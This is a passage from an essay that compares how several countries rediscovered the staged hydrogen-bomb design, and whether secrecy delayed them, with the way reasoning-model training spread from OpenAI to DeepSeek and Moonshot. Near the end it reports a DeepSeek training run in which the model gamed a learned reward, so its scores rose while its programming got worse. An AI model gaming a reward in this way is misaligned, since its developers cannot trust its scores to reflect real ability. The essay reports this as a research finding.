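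### What each team had from outside

| Country | Proof that it worked | Debris | Spies | Former colleagues and partners | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Mike, which it misread, then Bravo | Collected after Mike, with no known result | Fuchs, on American work up to 1946 | None | None known |
| Britain | American and Soviet tests | From American tests in 1954 and the Soviet test of 1955 | None known | Wartime work at Los Alamos, later visits | Knew of the two stages by 1955, source unknown |
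| China | Tests by three countries | No known analysis | Unproven story about Fuchs in 1959 | Soviet layer-cake model and help with plants | A newspaper sentence, photographs of missiles |
| France | Tests by four countries | Nothing useful | None known | A visit to the Nevada test site in 1958 | Tips on the size of American weapons, then Cook's confirmation |

Whether the four succeeded without access to American work depends on which work is meant. The Soviet Union had detailed reports on American research up to 1946, but nobody has shown that it had anything on the staged design. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and Davidenko collected fallout from Mike for analysis, but a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain by mistake. Khariton later said that Soviet fallout analysis was too poorly organised at the time to produce useful results. This is further evidence against the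 theory that Mike's debris gave the design away, though it doesn't rule out that Bravo's did.

Britain was the least independent of the four. Its scientists had former colleagues at Los Alamos and debris from foreign tests to study. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the United States gave samples from Soviet tests to "nobody else but to the British". Aldermaston did its own work on turning the idea of two stages into a bomb, which was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

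China has the best claim to have worked without American help. Bethe called its success "a puzzle to which I have no solution", but it is less puzzling now that the Chinese participants have described their work. The Nuclear Museum's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) calls the Chinese atomic bomb project "mostly independent" but says it benefited greatly from Soviet support and Western sources. That description also fits the hydrogen bomb, except that the Soviet contribution to its design was a false start.

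The French found the design themselves but needed Cook, who was British, to tell them it was the right one. His advice may have drawn partly on American work, because by 1967 Britain had been receiving American weapon designs for nine years. Nuclear test debris did not help the French. Bethe recalled that they collected it on the ground, less effectively than the Americans did, and that the Americans shared none of theirs with them.

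Wellerstein and Geist concluded in Physics Today that all the national programmes reinvented the bomb "to various degrees". China probably reinvented the most of the staged design, followed by the Soviet Union, France and Britain.

### Proof of possibility

Before they had a workable design, all four countries knew that another country had built a hydrogen bomb. The United States could have kept this from them only by never testing the weapon.

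Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible mainly changed how a team responded to failure. In 1950 the collapse of the classical Super made many American scientists doubt that any hydrogen bomb could work. In the first half of 1965 both designs the Chinese were working on failed, but the ministry only changed its plan and carried on, because a failed calculation now counted only against a particular design.

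Foreign tests also gave the Chinese a timetable. According to Zhang, when the ministry set 1968 as its target, Liu Jie explained that meeting it would make China the fastest nuclear state to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. An American official in 1950 could not have set a date as confidently.

Once the weapons were in service, rivals could learn more than they had from the tests. Both the Chinese and the French drew conclusions from the size or shape of foreign bombs and missiles. A government can hide the inside of a warhead much more easily than the missile that carries it, especially if the missile is meant to deter an enemy.

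Still, proof of possibility did not supply the idea, as the long French search shows.

### Why China finished before France

American secrecy applied to both France and China. France should have overcome it more easily, because it had better computers and had built a fission bomb four years and eight months before China.

China's government wanted the hydrogen bomb much more than France's did. In January 1964, before China had tested any bomb, the committee in charge of the programme sent Mao a report on the five-year plan for 1966 to 1970. It proposed that the central task for atomic energy be to settle whether China would have atomic and hydrogen bombs. France's military planning law for 1965 to 1970 mentioned hydrogen weapons only in a phrase about improving nuclear charges, and nobody brought them up in the parliamentary debate. When the weapons directorate began preparing the 1966 tests,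 the Defence Ministry advised against using hydrogen bomb research to justify them. France was in no great hurry to deploy the weapon either. Its missile submarines entered service in 1972 with fission weapons and did not carry hydrogen bombs until 1976.

Cost also mattered, but it was partly a choice. France was richer than China but paid for air, sea and land weapons at the same time, which Billaud and Journé now think was wasteful.

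With only two countries to compare, the effects of luck and priority are hard to separate. Yu Min might have taken another year to see what was wrong with the layer cake, and Carayol might have persuaded Limeil to back his design in April 1967 if he had been more forceful. But the French and Chinese intervals differ by more than six years, and American secrecy cannot explain the difference because both countries faced it.

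### How long secrecy delayed them

A better estimate of what secrecy achieved would count only the time when a country could have used the American idea but did not have it. The count would start once the idea existed, the country had tested a fission bomb, and its leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb. It would stop when the country's physicists had a workable design.

This period lasted about three years for the Soviet Union, from March 1951 to about April 1954. Britain took twenty-one months, from the Cabinet's decision in July 1954 to the two-stage design of April 1956. China took a little over a year, from its first fission test to Yu's calculations. France took fifteen months, from de Gaulle's demand in January 1966 to Carayol's note, or twenty if the count ends when the directorate accepted the design.

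These figures are rough. They may be too high, because the physicists were also learning skills and writing computer programs they would have needed anyway. They may also be too low, because a country that already had the idea could have started designing the weapon before its first fission test, and the French ministry might have been more willing to pay for a hydrogen bomb if someone could have shown it a working design.

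Even so, the estimates suggest that secrecy delayed each country by one to three years. That could explain nearly all of the Soviet lag behind Mike but only a small part of China's fourteen-year lag, since China did not test a fission bomb until almost twelve of those years had passed. Secrecy about the design therefore seems to have gained the most time against the Soviet Union, the rival already closest to the United States. The much longer Chinese and French lags mostly had other causes.

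### Are discoveries inevitable?

Sociologists call a discovery a "multiple" when several people make it independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 multiples in an article on whether inventions are inevitable. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the discoveries needing special explanation are therefore those made only once.

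In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, because people had kept rediscovering it for centuries.

The hydrogen bomb looks like a good example of independent discovery. By the 1950s the physics was widely known, and governments were paying large teams to study the problem. Bethe described the American discovery as a series of accidents, which is the kind of explanation Merton distrusted. Four later discoveries of the same design seem to count against Bethe's account.

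But Merton's theory is hard to test, because if only one person finds something, a supporter can always reply that others would have found it later. Merton wrote of discoveries as "potential multiples", and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the theory "apparently incorrigible".

A list of multiples also leaves out all the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another researcher reached the result first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, the figure for independent discovery was 2.9 per cent.

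These rates imply that many ideas will not soon be discovered a second time. If the chance that someone else finds an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody else finds it in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is 12 per cent.

Clancy argues that the higher rate is plausible for ideas whose importance is visible in advance, because many more people look for them. The ideas most at risk of being lost are those that only later prove important. The hydrogen bomb was never an obscure idea, but until the Mike test nobody knew whether one could be built. The test removed that doubt and gave governments a reason to keep funding the kind of attention that Merton thought necessary.

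Clancy also gives examples of scientists cut off from each other's work. During the First World War, citations to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides drifted towards different topics. After the Cold War, an American mathematician found Soviet work that helped him with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. The weapons laboratories also followed different paths while they were isolated, but they were all trying to reproduce something they knew existed, so their agreement on a design is less remarkable than it would be in ordinary science.

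A recent large-scale test only partly supports Merton. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for breakthroughs that displaced the same earlier paper, and counted these as multiples. If discoveries were independent and equally likely, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are rare. They found far more large groups than this distribution predicts, both in their own data and in Merton's collection of 264 cases. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions but that the multiples are not independent.

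The second conclusion is more convincing than the first. Two papers can replace the same older one without making the same discovery, so the method probably overcounts multiples. The large groups could also arise among independent researchers if some problems attract many more people than others. Both explanations fit the hydrogen bomb, which drew large teams partly because other countries had already built one.

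### The teams that are missing

Only the Americans found the complete design without knowing that it was possible, although Sakharov had the general idea of staging before Ulam did. The other countries found it after the American Mike test, which suggests that a good group of physicists will probably find the design once it knows there is one to find. If every country had found it without knowing it was possible, that would have been strong evidence that any good group was bound to find it.

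Even that claim rests on a small sample. If each of the four teams had a 50% chance of success, all four would still have succeeded one time in sixteen. The teams could also keep trying, so their success partly reflects how long their governments were willing to wait.

The sample is also biased because it includes only countries that tested a staged bomb, which leaves out any team that gave up early. By the end of 1968, every country that had tested a fission bomb had also tested a staged one, so any missing teams gave up before testing a fission bomb or never started. The record is therefore a fair guide to what determined nuclear powers could do, but a poor guide to the chances of countries without a fission bomb.

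There could easily have been fewer successes, since an early test ban might have stopped Britain and a longer delay might have stopped France. If one of them had failed, a historian might have credited American secrecy when the real cause was a treaty or a budget cut.

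## Why so few states built the weapon after the idea became public

No country since France has built a staged hydrogen bomb that outside experts generally accept as genuine. Yet the general idea has been public since 1979, and an American experiment in the 1960s had already shown that newly qualified physicists could design a fission bomb from open sources. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, more countries should have followed.

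### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in 1960, American analysts began to talk about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would do the same. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn how far such a country could get in designing a weapon on its own. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the reports, but government reviewers removed nearly all the technical content.

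Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a fission weapon that, in small numbers, would give "a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information, and they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the reaction of someone who knew the answer might have given it away. William Cook's remarks to a French attaché in 1967 showed how useful such a hint can be.

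The work took almost three years and about three person-years of effort, though the laboratory had expected it to take one year. In April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test" on paper, and Dobson and Selden then briefed officials around the country. They didn't learn whether the bomb would have worked until after their final briefing, at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

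When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who became famous in the mid-1970s for designing an atomic bomb, supports him. Bethe looked at the design and dismissed it as worthless, according to a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy published in Inference (2021). The Livermore team also said it had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: it knew a bomb could be built, and it could read two decades of published physics and engineering.

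The experiment covered only the design, which was a small part of the cost of a weapon. An appendix estimated that plants to produce the fissile material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. A country would need these plants and staff to make use of the design, which three young men had produced part-time.

The team thought its fission design was credible without a test, but wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Bethe had also thought that nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb before a test.

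### The Progressive case

In 1976 Herbert York published a history of the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb. He attacked the secrecy around the weapon but left out the one central fact that was still secret. Howard Morland, a young journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, decided to find it. He believed that official secrecy made citizens leave the subject to experts. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, Morland spent two years reading public sources, talking to former laboratory staff and trying out ideas on physicists who had no access to classified information.

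*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the article and sent a copy to the Department of Energy in February 1979 to have the facts checked. The department replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. On 26 March the federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. Warren believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

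The government argued that information from public sources could still be restricted data if someone put it together in a way that harmed national security. Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement, writing that large parts of the article described the essential design and that he did not believe scientists outside the government programmes knew it. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same facts and that other countries already had them or could get them. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of the press did not allow a peacetime ban based on conjecture.

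Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb, because that required a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The magazine's side had argued that other countries would get the weapon sooner or later anyway. Warren accepted that this might be true, but answered that time can matter a great deal. He also thought it would be worse to allow publication wrongly than to block it wrongly, because a court could later correct a wrong done to a magazine but not a nuclear war.

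Warren's point about blind alleys was historically accurate. The Soviet Union spent years on the Tube, and China went back to the layer cake after one of its own leading theorists had rejected it. A correct account would have helped a country in their position, but very few countries were in that position in 1979. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and analysts believed that Israel had untested weapons. Warren named no country that the article would help.

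He also reasoned that the information could not be easy to find, since only five countries had the hydrogen bomb more than 26 years after the United States first exploded one. This argument was weaker, because India was the only country that had openly tested a fission bomb and not gone on to a hydrogen bomb. The number was low more because few countries had fission bombs than because the United States had kept the secret well.

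The government could not contain the information even while the injunction was in force. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his answer was classified and the defendants were not allowed to read it. The government also accidentally released some classified material during the case.

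Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, then wrote his own account of the weapon in a letter to another senator. A small Madison newspaper published it on 16 September, and the Justice Department gave up the next day. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, put the legal costs by then at $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and Morland's article came out in November.

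Wellerstein thinks the government dropped the case because it might have lost. This avoided a ruling on whether information can be "born classified", so the principle survived, and proposals to classify AI research could one day raise it again. Reporters at Morland's press conference met his revelation with what he called "polite uninterest", and some of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought he had been rash.

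### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers, and called this the "greatest possible danger and hazard". By the end of 1979 six countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel probably had untested ones. Kennedy was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent, and governments negotiated a treaty partly because of warnings like his. The low count therefore doesn't prove that he misjudged how many countries could build a bomb.

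The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) still counts only nine nuclear-armed states in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The warhead numbers in the table are SIPRI (2026) estimates and include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First nuclear test | Warheads, January 2026 | Staged bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Tested 1952 |
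| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | Tested 1955 |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 | Tested 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Tested 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Tested 1966 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Claimed 1998, disputed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | None claimed |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Claimed 2017, disputed |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 | None acknowledged |

India said one of the devices it exploded in May 1998 was a hydrogen bomb. Foreign seismologists doubted it had been as powerful as the government claimed. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to prepare the tests, said the device had fallen well short of its design, but India's atomic energy officials denied this. A staged bomb that worked at the first attempt would have been remarkable for a country with only one earlier nuclear test, 24 years before. Britain had two disappointing tests before it succeeded.

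North Korea announced in September 2017 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. Most outside estimates put the explosion between 100 and 300 kilotons, much larger than its earlier ones. But size alone does not show what kind of bomb it was, since China's layer-cake test of May 1966 was stronger than its first staged one. Both the Indian and the North Korean tests took place underground, where little debris escapes, so other countries could not study them as the Americans had studied the Soviet layer cake. North Korea's claim is more plausible than India's, because this was its sixth test and the explosion was so much larger than before, but outsiders have not been able to confirm it.

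Four countries matched the American achievement in the sixteen years after Mike, while the design was secret. In the 47 years since Morland's article, no other country has done so beyond dispute. Wellerstein makes a similar point about the rest of the Cold War, with Israel as a possible exception. The article gave only a general description, though it may have helped India or North Korea in ways outsiders can't see. Warren formally found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' programmes, but nobody can point to any such damage so far.

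### Controlling the material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eight weeks before the French hydrogen bomb test. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, under which international inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants. In return, the five promise to work towards disarmament. Supplier countries later made their own agreements on what they would export, forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used material from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

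These controls apply to obtaining fissile material, which the Livermore experiment left out. Jeremy Bernstein, the physicist who wrote the Inference review, concludes that the information has long been in circulation and that fissile material is much harder to get. Wellerstein agrees that large enrichment plants should have made nuclear weapons "very easy to control" from a technical standpoint, and takes the failure to control them as a sign that the problem is political. Iraq supports the case for material controls. It had money, a determined government and some success in buying equipment, but by its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War it had not produced enough material for a single bomb.

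Material controls have also failed several times. Pakistan learned how to enrich uranium through Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for the European enrichment company URENCO. Dennis, citing news reports, adds that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Khan later ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and confessed on Pakistani television in 2004. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested its first bomb three years later. SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads and now has enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

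The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, shows another weakness of controls on fissile material. The Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, at the end of the Second World War and put him to work on centrifuges, which he knew nothing about. His design was far more efficient than the one the Americans had tried and abandoned. After his release in 1956, he found that it was also better than anything in the West, and he joined the industry there. According to Inference, Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of his. Knowledge of how to make fissile material spread much as knowledge of bomb design did, as people moved and copied each other's work. A control on a scarce input lasts only until rivals can make the input themselves, which also matters for chip controls, often compared with controls on fissile material.

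Apart from the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, no country has tested a nuclear weapon while it was a member. This is limited evidence that the treaty works, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, perhaps because they wanted the bomb. Iraq and Libya are more informative because they cheated while they were members. Neither got a weapon. Iraq's programme ended with a war and the inspections that followed, and Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. In both cases the difficulty of making fissile material seems to have delayed the programme long enough for other governments to stop it.

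### Skill that cannot be bought

The knowledge that got out in 1967 and 1979 was what MacKenzie and Spinardi call explicit knowledge. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers whatever people can put into words or symbols and so can store and copy. They argue that explicit knowledge is not enough to build a weapon, because a new team has to acquire tacit knowledge for itself.

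Mackenzie and Spinardi summarised their evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The article points out that Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists set out simply to copy it, with Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had taken part in the wartime project and also took longer than the Americans. Even people at Los Alamos had underestimated this part of the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Teller not to join the new laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

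The Soviet case is less clear than it looks because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, a country devastated by war also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. The date of the first test therefore doesn't show how many of the four years were spent acquiring skill. Pakistan is a better example in one respect, since it reportedly received both a blueprint and some material. Dennis judges that this gift did little to speed up Pakistan's bomb, because its engineers still had to learn the work. But he relies on news reports for the gift, and Pakistan's own decisions about when to finish a weapon could also explain the pace.

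The Livermore experiment does not refute the argument about skill. Frank made much the same argument when he briefed officials on the result, saying that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding than blueprints. Dobson and Selden never had to machine a part or find out why a component kept failing. But they reached a sound design without any of the experience that professional designers consider essential. Dennis reports that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Such experience probably matters more for a light, advanced warhead than for a first bomb.

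MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa's secret programme had to some extent done so. Skills also do not stay scarce for ever. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for one gifted technician in each laboratory, until companies built it into a machine that anyone could buy. Some of the skills needed to make a bomb have likewise been built into equipment, which newer nuclear states have been able to buy but earlier ones had to make.

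A lack of tacit knowledge may explain why some programmes were still unfinished when other governments intervened. It cannot by itself explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, because most countries never got far enough to find the work difficult.

### Countries that could have and did not

For decades, Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden have had the industry and the scientists to build a fission bomb. Safeguards make it harder to do so unnoticed, but these countries could have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as India did, so their restraint needs a political explanation.

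Germany and Japan have not built the weapon partly because the United States has promised to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States also used its position as protector to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop work towards a bomb. These guarantees have recently come into question. SIPRI reports that in 2025 Germany and several other European states wanted to add arrangements with France and Britain to those they have with the United States, and that by March 2026 President Macron was discussing this with Germany. They were looking for another protector, which suggests that protection reduces the demand for national weapons. If no protector proved reliable, some of them might reconsider building their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would restrain them less than it once did, since its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without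 an agreed final document.

Sweden had no such guarantee during the Cold War. It worked on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave up the idea and signed the treaty. Its leaders decided that the bomb would cost too much and make the country a target. As Asterisk's essay suggests, lack of interest has probably kept more states from building the bomb than any control has. The two are hard to separate, because safeguards give each country some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and so one less reason to want its own.

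### Stopping at the fission bomb

None of this explains why India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not all built an undisputed hydrogen bomb. All four have fissile material and experienced designers, and the idea has been published.

States with fission bombs may not need a hydrogen bomb, because a fission bomb can destroy the centre of a city, which is enough to deter most attacks. Duncan Sandys and the French armed forces took much the same view in the 1950s and 1960s. Wellerstein argues that the distinction between the two weapons later mattered much less. When India announced its hydrogen bomb in 1998, people were alarmed that India and Pakistan were preparing for nuclear war at all, and paid little attention to the type of bomb.

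They have also had fewer chances to test. China exploded its first staged device in its fifth nuclear test, and no country has done so in fewer. By the 1990s each test did serious political damage to the country that held it, and in 1996 most governments signed a treaty to ban tests, although it has never come into force. Israel has never openly tested a nuclear weapon. India faced sanctions after its 1998 tests and announced it would hold no more, so its scientists could not settle their argument over whether its hydrogen bomb had worked.

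## How the training of reasoning models spread between AI laboratories

Unlike India's bomb designers, AI developers can usually repeat their tests. They can try a new model on published exam questions as often as they like, and so can anyone else with access to it. On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o1 and released an early version, so competitors could soon see that it worked. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but a little over four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released models of about the same ability and publicly described their methods. This is the closest parallel in AI to the rediscoveries of the staged bomb.

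### Rewarding correct answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage but often goes wrong on problems that take many steps. By 2022 researchers had found that models do better if they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. At first developers improved this reasoning mainly by training models on solutions that people had written, which was slow and tied the models to human methods.

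Reasoning models depend more on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, than earlier language models do. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the attempts that scored well. This works best on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics the program compares the final number with the known answer, and in programming it runs the code against tests, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

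Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues set out DeepSeek's version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the software compared the reward for each attempt with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt, and *A* sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Then *A* is about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, the rewards are all the same, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some hard problems some of the time, much as a staged bomb needs a working fission bomb.

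The training also needs questions whose answers software can check reliably. DeepSeek used roughly 80,000 such questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, but left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, mostly reported results. On the AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. o1 also beat experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI for comparison, on a set of difficult science questions.

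OpenAI wrote much less about how it had trained o1. It credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought, and said that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It listed habits the model had learned, such as correcting its mistakes and changing approach when one failed, and published a few examples of the model's reasoning. It did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. Three of the researchers discussed o1 publicly that October in OpenAI's forum talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), but the published summary of the talk covers the same general points.

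OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from its customers and gave them a summary instead. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished, and it did not want users to see it in that state. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as another reason and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

Rivals could learn more from OpenAI's announcement than the Soviet Union could from the Mike test, which Beria misread. OpenAI named the general method and reported that using more of it improved results. DeepSeek's researchers were in roughly the position of Ward and Roberts at Aldermaston, who knew that the American bomb had two stages and had to work out the rest. A company probably finds it harder to stay silent than a government does, because it has to give customers and investors some reason to believe in its product.

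### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. The researchers had started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released the month before. They first used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, to train a model called R1-Zero. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew longer, because it spent more of them checking and revising its working.

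R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its written reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at tasks such as writing. For R1, the team began with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), it was important that the team built up fragile reasoning skills on checkable problems before adding rewards based on human preferences.

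The table gives some results from DeepSeek's paper, with the December 2024 version of o1 for comparison. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
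| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but was well behind on factual questions, which probably depend more on the base model than on reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may have differed. The comparison has some independent support from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models. R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, in a ranking adjusted for the style of the answers.

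In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplementary material gave the cost of training for the first time. It was $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each.

That figure covers the training of R1-Zero and R1 and the preparation of examples, but not salaries or the team's earlier experiments on a smaller model. It also leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news report by Elizabeth Gibney. The team used Nvidia H800 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China in 2023.

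The figure does show that the step from a base model to a reasoning model added only about a twentieth to the cost of the base model. Guo and colleagues concluded that the step requires hard questions, a reliable way of checking the answers and enough compute. A company that already had a strong base model was thus in much the same position as a country that already had fission bombs. The comparison fails in one respect, because fissile material was hard to obtain, while anyone could download a good base model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta by January 2025.

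### How soon others followed

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 within a day or so of R1. *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (The Decoder, 21 January 2025) reported the company's claim that the model matched or exceeded both o1 and R1. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), described a method about as simple as DeepSeek's. According to the report, "prior published work has not produced competitive results", so the open literature evidently did not contain a working recipe.

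Moonshot cannot have copied DeepSeek's paper, since nobody could train and test such a model in a few days. Staff could have moved or gossip spread between the two companies earlier, but nobody has shown that either happened. If the two worked separately, Merton would have called the result a multiple, though both teams knew about o1, so they were no more isolated from the first discovery than the later bomb designers were.

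Alibaba, a third Chinese company, was close behind. *Beyond Model Scaling* dates the release of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B to March 2025, but DeepSeek had already compared some of its own models with a preview version from 2024. Alibaba's team must therefore have started work before it could read about R1.

After January 2025 laboratories could follow a published method, so it makes little sense to speak of rediscovery. *RLVE* (2025) cites an early example, DeepScaleR. Its developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had released, and announced that they had surpassed the early version of o1 in mathematics with a model less than one four-hundredth the size of R1. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 itself 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might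 have been "inspired by R1 one way or another".

The paper also warned other teams about a method that had failed. If a second model, rather than a fixed rule, scores the answers, the first model may learn to get high scores without giving better answers. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. Judge Warren had worried that Morland's article would give readers this sort of help. The article had no visible effect, whereas other teams began to use DeepSeek's paper within weeks. Most of Morland's readers had no fissile material, but DeepSeek's readers could download a base model and rent the chips to train a small one.

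### How independent DeepSeek was

DeepSeek had proof from September 2024 that a reasoning model was possible. It already had some of the parts, including the reinforcement learning procedure behind R1, which its staff had published in a paper in early 2024. The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song with proposing the procedure and introducing fixed rules for scoring mathematics. It credits Peiyi Wang and Guo with showing that rewarding a model only for the outcome leads it to produce long chains of thought.

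The paper does not date Wang and Guo's finding. If they made it before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek might have reached a reasoning model with no hint from OpenAI. If they made it afterwards, they probably learned where to look from the announcement. Sakharov had the general idea of staging before Ulam did, but he still needed five more years and news of the Bravo test.

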